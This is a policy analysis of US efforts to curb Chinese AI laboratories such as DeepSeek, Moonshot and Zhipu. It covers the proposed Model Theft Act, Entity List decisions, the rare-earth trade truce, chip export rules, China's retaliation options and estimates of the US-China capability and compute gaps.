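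A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters in use at any moment, times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

On this measure alone, an American could have invested in V3's developer but would have had to report the investment. The ban would apply if the developer was planning a model about three times as demanding as V3, and most leading laboratories would be planning one.

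Congress has since put such limits into law. The Star's *US Congress unveils bill with curbs on China tech investment* (2025) reported that the compromise version of that year's defence bill restricted American investment in sensitive Chinese sectors, after similar provisions failed the year before. President Trump signed the bill on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

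### What would the Model Theft Act add?

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April 2026. Most of its penalties already exist, but the bill would require the government to investigate distillation and publish names.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) avoids the trade-secret problem by defining a new kind of misconduct, the "model extraction attack". This means extracting a closed American model's capabilities without permission to build or improve another model. The developer must also have bypassed access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms of service that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from query patterns, such as many accounts acting together or traffic that matches another model's development schedule.

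The definition is broad enough that a foreign company could count as an attacker even if it used its real name, paid what it owed and broke only the terms of service. The bill covers any foreign company that carries out such an attack, not only Chinese ones.

Once the bill became law, the government would have 180 days to determine which companies had carried out attacks and which had supplied the false accounts. It would report to Congress within 210 days and update the report every year for three years. It would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those responsible for attacks in the past year. The president could, but would not have to, block the property of any company the government identified.

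The Entity List provision is weaker than it appears because it would require BIS and the other agencies on the End-User Review Committee to vote only on companies identified after the initial assessment was complete. The assessment itself would presumably identify the laboratories accused in February 2026, so the bill wouldn't require a vote on them, though the committee could still hold one under its existing powers. Because of the one-year limit, the public list might also omit old campaigns unless the laboratories had continued them.

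Just Security defends making sanctions optional rather than automatic, because a president could then bargain by delaying them or offering to withhold them. It also supports the investigation because the public evidence has come mainly from the American companies that accuse the laboratories. Government findings could show how much distillation contributed to a particular Chinese model. The government would still depend on those companies for much of its data, but it could compare their records with its own intelligence.

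IAPS thinks the bill is strong but incomplete. It wants Congress to add the missing clause on trade secrets and bar federal agencies from using models made by the companies concerned, with exceptions for research and national security. It also wants the government to study whether competition law prevents American labs from sharing information about attacks, and wants agencies to be allowed to share confidential reports with one another.

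The bill was not law in mid-November 2026, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). Its supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, listed the bill among the China measures it promoted in June. Huizenga proposed adding the whole act to the defence bill as a separate division (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

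The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, and none is named after Huizenga's act. His plan for a separate division therefore failed, although negotiators may have put some of the act's provisions elsewhere in the bill.

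### Escalation in three phases

Just Security proposed in March 2026 that BIS first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List with a presumption of denial. The government would move to blocking sanctions only if the laboratories didn't change their behaviour.

In the second, the president would declare an emergency over the misappropriation of American AI and sign a new order under IEEPA. American cloud companies could no longer rent computing power to the three laboratories for training. OFAC would block the executives and engineers directly involved in distillation, along with the businesses that supplied false accounts. The laboratories would also go on the Section 1260H and NS-CMIC lists.

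In the third phase, OFAC would fully block the laboratories and could also sanction foreign cloud providers, data centre operators and chip smugglers that continued to help them. In each phase, the government would say what the laboratories had to do to get relief, such as making verifiable commitments to stop distilling American models and dismantle their networks of false accounts.

Just Security expects the Entity List designations to cause little immediate disruption for American and allied companies, but concedes that the later phases would hurt businesses and governments that have built Chinese AI into their work. The restrictions on cloud services would also affect customers and data centres unconnected with the three laboratories. China could retaliate, most seriously by restricting exports of critical minerals. Each step would require evidence that the government might not yet have.

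A gradual approach gives the laboratories a reason to change their behavior, which sudden blocking would not. It also gives them time to move money and contracts beyond American reach before the third phase. Sanctions relief would also be hard to administer, because if American companies report no more suspicious traffic, this could mean either that a laboratory has stopped or that it is hiding better.

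The second phase might trigger the third by accident. In early 2025, Chinese corporate records showed that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, controlled a large majority of the company. If he still owned at least half and OFAC blocked him, the 50 per cent rule would automatically block DeepSeek as well. To avoid this, OFAC would have to leave him off the list or issue a licence for dealings with his company.

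By early December 2026 the government had not published an Entity List designation for any of the three laboratories, so the first phase had not begun. The November remote-access rule achieved part of what was planned for the second phase. But it applies to Chinese customers in general, whether or not they have distilled anyone's model, so a laboratory cannot escape it by stopping distillation.

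## Why has the United States held back from its strongest measures?

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". By early December the government had used neither against DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. The law allowed it to act, since BIS needs only reasonable cause and a majority vote to list a company. Officials had reportedly already held that vote on DeepSeek. The best-supported explanation is that the administration feared upsetting a trade truce that protects American supplies of Chinese rare earths, though this doesn't explain everything Washington did that autumn.

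### The April memo

Kratsios's memo of 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, went to the heads of the executive departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. It committed the administration to four things:

- telling American AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, including the tactics and the actors involved;
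- helping those companies coordinate their defences;
- developing best practices with industry for detecting and stopping distillation; and
- exploring "a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

Only the last of these could directly harm a Chinese laboratory, and it set no deadline and specified no penalty. The Next Web pointed out that the memo was a policy statement, not an executive order, and came with no sanctions or listings. Defense One (2026) noted that it also named no companies. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping about three weeks later, which gave officials a reason to keep the memo vague.

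The State Department was more specific in its diplomacy. Just Security cites reports that on 24 April the department told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

IAPS wanted the White House to follow the memo with specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Just Security was more comfortable with the memo's open wording, which leaves room to bargain, but conceded that legal powers will not deter anyone until the government uses them or credibly threatens to.

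### The listings that Commerce did not publish

On 16 June 2026 Reuters reported that the End-User Review Committee had voted in 2025 to list DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The administration had not published the listings because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. *美国暂缓将DeepSeek及百余家公司列入贸易黑名单* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that at least 75 of the companies were Chinese firms that make advanced chips, chip-making equipment or AI models.

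Reuters relied on anonymous sources, one of whom said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. According to *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), BIS did not respond directly and said only that it used many tools every day, including the Entity List. Philip Luck of CSIS, a Washington think tank, said that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, which is easy to check, and that this was the longest gap in more than a decade.

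The committee voted before OpenAI and Anthropic published their accusations in February 2026, so it cannot have relied on Anthropic's figures. The case against DeepSeek was probably based mainly on other conduct. Stan notes that a senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations.

BIS had resumed adding companies by November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex and five others. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) names all seven, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are not among them.

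### The trade truce and rare earths

Trump and Xi agreed on the truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and its port fees on Chinese ships, and cut some tariffs. China suspended its newest rare-earth controls and several measures against American companies, and promised to buy soybeans.

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the powerful magnets used in cars, missiles and factory machinery. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. New mines and refineries take years to build, so American manufacturers cannot quickly switch to other suppliers.

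Twice in 2025, the United States withdrew export controls in deals that also eased Chinese restrictions on rare earths. In April, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Shortages followed, and Ford briefly stopped production at a Chicago plant. In May, BIS restricted sales of chip-design software to China, but lifted the restrictions in early July after Beijing agreed to approve more rare-earth exports.

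The second case began with the Affiliates Rule at the end of September. Ten days later, China announced controls on five more rare earths. It also said foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the products' value. The usual American threshold for US content is 25 per cent. China also planned to review case by case any sales for the most advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. In November the two governments suspended both sets of rules.

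An official at BIS could reasonably conclude from this that listing 100 Chinese companies would put rare-earth supplies at risk. China's foreign ministry would not confirm the reported delay in June. But Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) said the delay, if true, was "a positive signal" for relations.

The truce is also short, so there is always another renewal to protect. Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that it would run until 10 January 2027, two months longer than planned. ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that he hoped for "a bigger deal" but did not promise one by then. He said China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. China announced its side of the extension on 9 November, and Trump and Xi were expected to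 hold their third meeting of the year that month (AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026)). They met in Shenzhen on 19 November, along with Vladimir Putin. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

But Washington still took some measures during the truce. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities over Google's trade secrets and ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. It announced the rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, three days before the summit. The administration would have waited until after the summit if its only aim had been to avoid offending Beijing.

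The truce therefore seems to have affected whom the United States targeted more than whether it acted. The October sanctions targeted one convicted engineer's start-up and its investor. The chip rule applies to suppliers and data centres outside China, and the federal ban covers only government use. None of these measures singled out a leading Chinese laboratory, although Apex belongs to a company that makes one of China's best-known model families.

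Washington may also be able to do more than it has without ending the truce, because China benefits from the truce too. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026), said Beijing wanted to prolong this "fragile stability" for as long as it could. The truce survived the autumn measures, which is consistent with his view. But those measures are weak evidence of how China would respond if the United States listed DeepSeek, which is far better known than Zhisuan or Megaspeed.

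### Chip sales

The administration has also wanted to allow sales to China of some technology that a listing would block. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The next month, BIS adopted case-by-case licensing for chips below 21,000 TPP with memory below a set speed. The H200 qualifies, but the Blackwell processors in GB300 servers are far above the TPP limit.

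The policy limits total sales of a chip to China to half its sales to American customers, and requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China. The government collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the country for testing, so it earns money from each sale. Supporters argue that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and takes business from Huawei.

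Each new Entity List entry with a presumption of denial would remove a possible customer. But listing three laboratories would hardly affect Nvidia, whose largest potential customers in China are companies like Alibaba and ByteDance. The full set of listings would cost American makers of chip-making equipment more. One of them, Applied Materials, estimated in October 2025 that the Affiliates Rule alone would cost it $600 million in revenue over the following year. Commercial interests therefore explain the delay in listing 100 companies better than they explain the treatment of DeepSeek.

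Nvidia's influence may also be declining. The Business Times describes Jensen Huang as close to Trump and perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington of selling AI hardware to China. He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after a personal scandal. Some members of Congress then used the scandal to promote three bills to restrict technology exports. It is too early to tell whether his departure will change policy. BIS listed Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, 11 days after he resigned, but the investigation of Megaspeed had begun in 2024.

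### Agencies, evidence and American users

The committee had reportedly approved the listings, and the obstacle arose afterwards, within Commerce, so a deadlock among agencies does not seem to explain the delay. The disagreement seems to be between officials who assess security risks and those who manage relations with China. Bessent does both jobs, since he threatened the sanctions in July and negotiated the truce extension in September. 齐 also reports that some American analysts blamed a broader inability to act or write new rules. That would fit the November chip rule, which unusually originated at the Treasury and the National Security Council.

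The public evidence on distillation is thin, but the government can list a company on classified evidence, and the committee evidently found the evidence on DeepSeek sufficient. Weak evidence may matter more for Moonshot and MiniMax, since it is unclear from accounts of the Reuters report whether either was among the companies the committee approved. The government might also want a stronger public case before it asks other countries to help enforce sanctions.

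American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models have reason to oppose blocking sanctions on the laboratories, but an Entity List designation would leave them free to run the models. Their interests could help explain why the administration has not imposed blocking sanctions, but not why it has held back the DeepSeek listing. Cloud providers, however, have reason to resist listings, and Just Security reports that industry groups have complained about the compliance burden the Model Theft Act would put on them.

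### How can China retaliate?

China has built its own system of lists and controls, partly on the American model. Rare earths give it the most leverage. China has suspended the rare earth controls it announced in October 2025, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that it extended the suspension by two months on 9 November. The suspension doesn't cover the licensing requirement from April 2025, so Beijing can still slow exports by taking longer over applications.

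China's export control list is its closest equivalent to the US Entity List. On 22 June 2026 the commerce ministry added ten American entities to it, and a spokesperson said this was a response to Washington expanding its list of Chinese military companies (Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026)). Chinese exporters may no longer send these entities dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The ban also covers people in other countries who would pass dual-use goods of Chinese origin to them, according to People's Daily's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). The ministry can approve exceptions for a genuine special need.

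Most of the ten are defence companies, including the drone maker Red Cat and Oshkosh Defense, which builds military vehicles. But the ministry also chose MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two companies trying to reduce American dependence on Chinese supplies. The Pentagon had agreed in July 2025 to become MP's largest shareholder. China retaliated in this way even though the Pentagon's list is one of Washington's milder measures.

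In October 2025 Beijing added TechInsights, a Canadian company that had taken apart Huawei's chips and published what it found, to its unreliable entity list. Chinese organisations may not do business with TechInsights or give it information. Under the truce, China has paused its measures against 11 other companies on the list. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that the November extension also covers China's pauses on additional tariffs, port fees and export controls for 16 American entities.

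The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 is broader. It lets the Chinese government freeze property in China, refuse visas and forbid dealings with people or organisations that help to make or carry out foreign sanctions against China. In December 2023 Beijing used it against Kharon, the American company that traces the subsidiaries of listed firms, over its research on Xinjiang. In October 2025 Beijing also sanctioned five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, but suspended those sanctions a month later under the truce.

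Chinese companies can also sue under this law if an organisation harms them by carrying out foreign sanctions. A multinational bank that closed DeepSeek's account to satisfy the Treasury could therefore face a lawsuit in China. If it kept the account open, it could face penalties in the United States.

China's regulators can also open cases against American companies. In 2023, they barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by Micron, an American memory-chip company, on security grounds. In September 2025, during trade talks in Madrid, the competition authority announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese law after buying another chip company. In November 2025, the White House said the truce included an end to China's investigations of American chip companies. The timing of these cases made them useful in negotiations, though they may also have had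 legal merit.

According to press reports, a newer option for Beijing is to limit foreign access to Chinese AI models. It already restricts exports of some recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say in the sale of TikTok's American business. It could stop laboratories from publishing new weights or selling access abroad. This would hurt American start-ups that rely on the models, but Chinese laboratories would also lose foreign customers and influence. Copies already downloaded would remain in use.

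### Warnings and measures

Beijing condemns almost every American restriction, but it does not always retaliate.

| American action in 2026 | China's response | Warning or measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of the Pentagon's list, June | Ten American entities added to the export control list | Measure, effective at once |
| Threat of sanctions over Kimi K3, July | Promise of "necessary measures" if the US harmed China's interests | Warning |
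| Sanctions over Google's secrets and ban on federal use of Chinese AI, October | Demand that Washington reverse both, and promise of "all necessary measures" | Warning |
| Rule on remote access to chips, November | Threat of countermeasures if Washington persists | Warning |

When the commerce ministry issued its warning in October, it also urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry did not specify any measures, the Associated Press noted in a report that ChinaTechNews carried as *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). Less than three weeks later, China extended its side of the truce. The sanctioned companies were small, and Beijing may not have thought them worth a trade dispute.

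On 17 November, China's foreign ministry called the chip rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry said the same day that China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Neither ministry announced a measure in its statement.

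The condition gives Beijing time to see how strictly BIS applies the rule. The grace period for existing Chinese customers lasts until February, so much of the harm to Chinese developers has yet to occur. China's simplest countermeasure would be to let its suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth controls expire in January, which would require no new law or list.

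## Have the measures slowed Chinese AI development?

Reports of serious delays at two Chinese laboratories appeared in late November 2026, but American sanctions and export controls may not be the main cause. American companies have also taken private measures to make their models harder to distil. Unlike chip controls, which affect every Chinese developer, an Entity List designation affects only the company named. If the private measures explain most of the delays, the delays are little evidence of whether listing DeepSeek or Moonshot would work.

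### The reported delays

On 26 November, Reuters reported that Zhipu (Z.ai) had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters, slightly more than Kimi K3. Two people familiar with the matter described the delay, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new limits on overseas computing could push that to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

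Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so that loss would delay its successor from January 2027 to around mid-2027. A person familiar with Moonshot also said that safeguards had slowed its work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the company switched to Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy.

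All of this comes from unnamed sources, and neither laboratory immediately responded to Reuters. A laboratory that misses a deadline may prefer to blame American measures rather than its own engineers. But blaming safeguards against distillation means admitting that it relied on distillation, so it has a reason not to invent this excuse. If the sources are right, their account also weakens Moonshot's claim that its engineering explains its success.

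The November rule on remote access cannot explain much of the delay so far, because it took effect only on 19 November and data centres may keep serving existing Chinese customers until February. Moonshot's 12-month interval is a forecast for a complete loss of access. The rule does not go that far, since smaller amounts of computing power still need no licence.

Moonshot would still have a lot to lose. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Moonshot is trying harder to rent capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 processor fell by 7 per cent within weeks, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. The drop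 is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, though new supply could also have caused it.

The private defences seem to have become effective only recently. In February, Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and in September it attributed more than 23 million. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Washington think tank SCSP, adds 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic may have become better at detecting such traffic, but it clearly had not kept the laboratories out by the summer. Just Security argued in the spring that private defences were only triage and would not deter Chinese laboratories. The Reuters report supports the claim about deterrence, since Moonshot apparently moved on to other companies' models, but it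 also suggests that the defences delayed the laboratories.

### Zhipu since its listing

Zhipu provides the best available evidence of how an Entity List designation affects an AI developer. In the 22 months after BIS listed it in January 2025, the company kept releasing models, raised about $560 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange and began moving to Chinese chips.

Zhipu released GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 in the second half of 2025. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding (programming tasks that a model carries out on its own), according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On 23 November, with GLM-5.5 delayed, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters.

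After the listing, Zhipu's training runs were also not noticeably smaller than those of most of its unlisted Chinese competitors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has estimated how many operations it took to train various models. The Chinese models in this table all came out in 2025.

| Model | Developer | On the Entity List? | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
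| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | No | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | Yes | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | No | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 3 | xAI (American) | No | 350 × 10²⁴ |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may have taken about three times as many operations as Zhipu's GLM-4.5, but Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. Zhipu is far closer to the other Chinese companies than any of them is to xAI, which used about 80 times as much computing power as Zhipu. It makes sense that the Chinese companies are close together, because they all faced the same general chip rules and could rent processors abroad.

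But nobody knows what Zhipu would have achieved without the listing. It may have paid more for the same computing power, or had its engineers spend time adapting its software to unfamiliar chips. BIS also did not choose Zhipu at random. A company with Zhipu's connections may have found it easier than an ordinary start-up to replace lost suppliers and attract investors, so the same restrictions might hurt a weaker laboratory more.

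Constantin reports that Zhipu has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. The listing gave Zhipu a strong reason to build one, because it has little hope of buying even the H200. Zhipu may therefore be less exposed to the November rule than Moonshot, which Washington has never listed. But Zhipu apparently still needs some foreign computing power, since the rule threatens to delay GLM-5.5.

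Even a listing that did hurt Zhipu might not slow China much. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three leading AI companies, while China has dozens of strong ones that take turns leading.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the American lead range from almost nothing to ten months, largely because they measure different things. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and measures how long Chinese developers take to match an American model's score. It has also compared the best open-weight models, most of which are now Chinese, with the best closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* makes a similar comparison using about 110 results from 17 tests, and separates tests with public questions from those with secret ones.

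Other estimates give the difference in scores as a percentage. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports an estimate from Stanford University's AI Index, and ChinaTechNews reports one from Bloomberg Intelligence.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | American and Chinese models | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Closed and open-weight models | 4 months on average |
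| *How far behind are open models?* | Closed and open-weight models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Closed and open-weight models, secret tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Stanford, March 2026 | Top American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | American and Chinese models | 6% |

The percentages are more useful for following a trend than for measuring the gap at any one time, because a difference of 3 per cent can be trivial on one test and represent a year's progress on another. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October.

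The longer lead on secret tests may be more accurate. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, and a model that has learned particular skills from another model's answers may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. The British and American evaluation that found Kimi K3 much weaker at cyber tasks fits this pattern. Even on the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12, though it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

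The gap has both narrowed and widened since 2023. Using Epoch AI's data, SCSP puts it at about 26 points on the ECI in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 points in November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5 points. In early 2026 a gap of 8 points corresponded to about four months, so 5 points would be two or three months if the frontier was still advancing at that rate.

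In the summer of 2026, American models therefore seem to have led Chinese ones by about three to six months on public tests, and by several months more on secret ones. The lead may have grown since then, because American companies have released new models while GLM-5.5 is late. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions a possible future gap of up to nine months, not a measured one.

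### How much computing power does each side have?

The American lead over China in computing power is much larger than the lead in capability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than that, and the Chinese share had been falling. The Federal Reserve's figure from October 2025 is higher, at 14 per cent, perhaps because it covers a different set of chips.

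Epoch AI's 5 per cent figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may be a large part of China's supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and news investigations. By the end of 2025, these had the combined computing power of nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100s. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimated with 90 per cent confidence that the total was equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's computing power, and including it would raise Chinese companies' share of the world total from 5 per cent to 7 or 8.

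Trade statistics provide independent but narrower evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Countries' records of the same trade often differ, but rarely by a factor of six. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

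ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated a higher total, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, by counting legal shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and computing power rented from Western cloud companies. Another author, in a second ChinaTalk analysis, estimated how much computing power China's AI industry would need for its known work and got 2.8 million. The two authors did not compare results until they had finished. The second author warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out, and that the demand estimate involved much more guesswork. H100-equivalents also don't measure a chip's memory capacity or how fast it exchanges data with other chips, both of which matter a lot in training.

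China cannot yet make up the shortage itself. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 processors in 2026, while American production will be about 6.89 million. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and Feith thinks they could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that their companies lack computing power.

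Some of the shortage would exist without export controls, since American companies also have more money to spend on data centres. But Chinese companies would surely buy more Nvidia chips if they could. They bought about a million in 2024, mostly versions that Nvidia had slowed to comply with US rules, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei reportedly made only 200,000 comparable chips that year.

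### What did earlier listings do?

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured what happened when BIS restricted Chinese companies. It covers all 732 Chinese organisations added to the Entity List and two related BIS lists, and uses a commercial database of business relationships to identify the American companies that had been supplying them.

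The researchers compared each affected supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that sold to other Chinese customers, from three years before a listing to three years after it. In this method, called difference-in-differences, the listing is the likely reason if the two groups followed the same trend beforehand and then diverged. The researchers analysed each round of listings separately before combining the results, because a supplier affected in an earlier round would make a poor comparison for one affected later.

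The share-price analysis covered 250 events between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 American suppliers. An affected supplier's shares fell by about 2.5 per cent more than market movements would predict. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion for all of them. Revenue, profit and employment also fell relative to similar firms, and banks lent to the suppliers on tighter terms. In a companion study, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that American mutual funds with more exposure to such suppliers had lower and more volatile returns.

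The suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with these customers than the comparison firms did, and started 60 to 68 per cent fewer new relationships with Chinese companies. They did not find enough customers elsewhere to make up for this within three years. A listing can therefore have a much wider effect than its legal terms require, probably because suppliers fear that a buyer will pass goods on to a listed company or be listed itself.

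The listed Chinese companies partly replaced what they had lost. They found new Chinese suppliers, and the revenue of their existing suppliers outside the United States rose. Some bought more chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML, until the Netherlands restricted ASML's exports several years later. An AI laboratory would find it harder to replace advanced processors, because US rules also cover most of those made abroad and Nvidia has no equal competitor.

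These results don't show how much a listing slows an AI laboratory, because the study measured costs to American suppliers, not their customers' technical progress. Its data end in 2023, before BIS listed Zhipu, and most of the targets made telecommunications, transport or electronic equipment. The average also includes companies on the Unverified List, a milder list for buyers that BIS could not check. The main comparison of company accounts left out 17 of the 156 suppliers because their biggest share-price fall did not come from their customer's first listing. Leaving them out makes large effects easier to find, though the results were similar, if less precise, with them included.

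### Which measure did what?

The best-supported conclusion is that chip controls have left Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have. Whether this has made their models worse, and by how much, is harder to say. The capability gap between American and Chinese models fell from 26 points to 3 in the 16 months after September 2023, while Washington was tightening its chip rules. This could mean that the rules failed, or that they were slow to affect models, since chips keep working for years after purchase and Just Security notes that Chinese firms stockpiled them. The gap widened again in 2025, possibly because the controls had started to affect Chinese models, but possibly because American laboratories made faster progress that year for unrelated reasons.

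More efficient training is another reason a chip shortage may not show up in the results. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 had almost the same ECI score, although xAI used nearly 90 times as much computing power. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, a practice known as distillation, but that analysts did not consider this the only explanation for China's progress. Efficiency and distillation are difficult to tell apart from outside because both let a developer get more from fewer chips. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, accepts that test scores alone cannot separate the two.

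Chip policy has also both tightened and loosened. The Institute for Progress (2026), another Washington think tank, estimated that the looser H200 sales policy that began in January 2026 could allow up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. If many of them arrive, Chinese models could improve even if the November rule works as intended.

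tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest dividing Chinese capability into two parts. One comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips and distillation, among other things. They are mainly interested in whether China would catch up if American laboratories slowed down, but the division is useful here too. Chip controls and defences against distillation both reduce the American part. Listing a single laboratory reduces it very little if the laboratory can still rent foreign chips and learn from American models, as Zhipu apparently could until this autumn.

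The next few months should make the causes easier to separate. Zhipu and Moonshot face the same private safeguards against distillation, but Moonshot depends more on overseas chips. If Moonshot falls much further behind schedule than Zhipu after the grace period ends in February, the remote-access rule is the more likely cause. If both are equally late, the safeguards or the difficulty of training models with three trillion parameters would be a better explanation.

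## How do sanctions change what the labs have reason to do?

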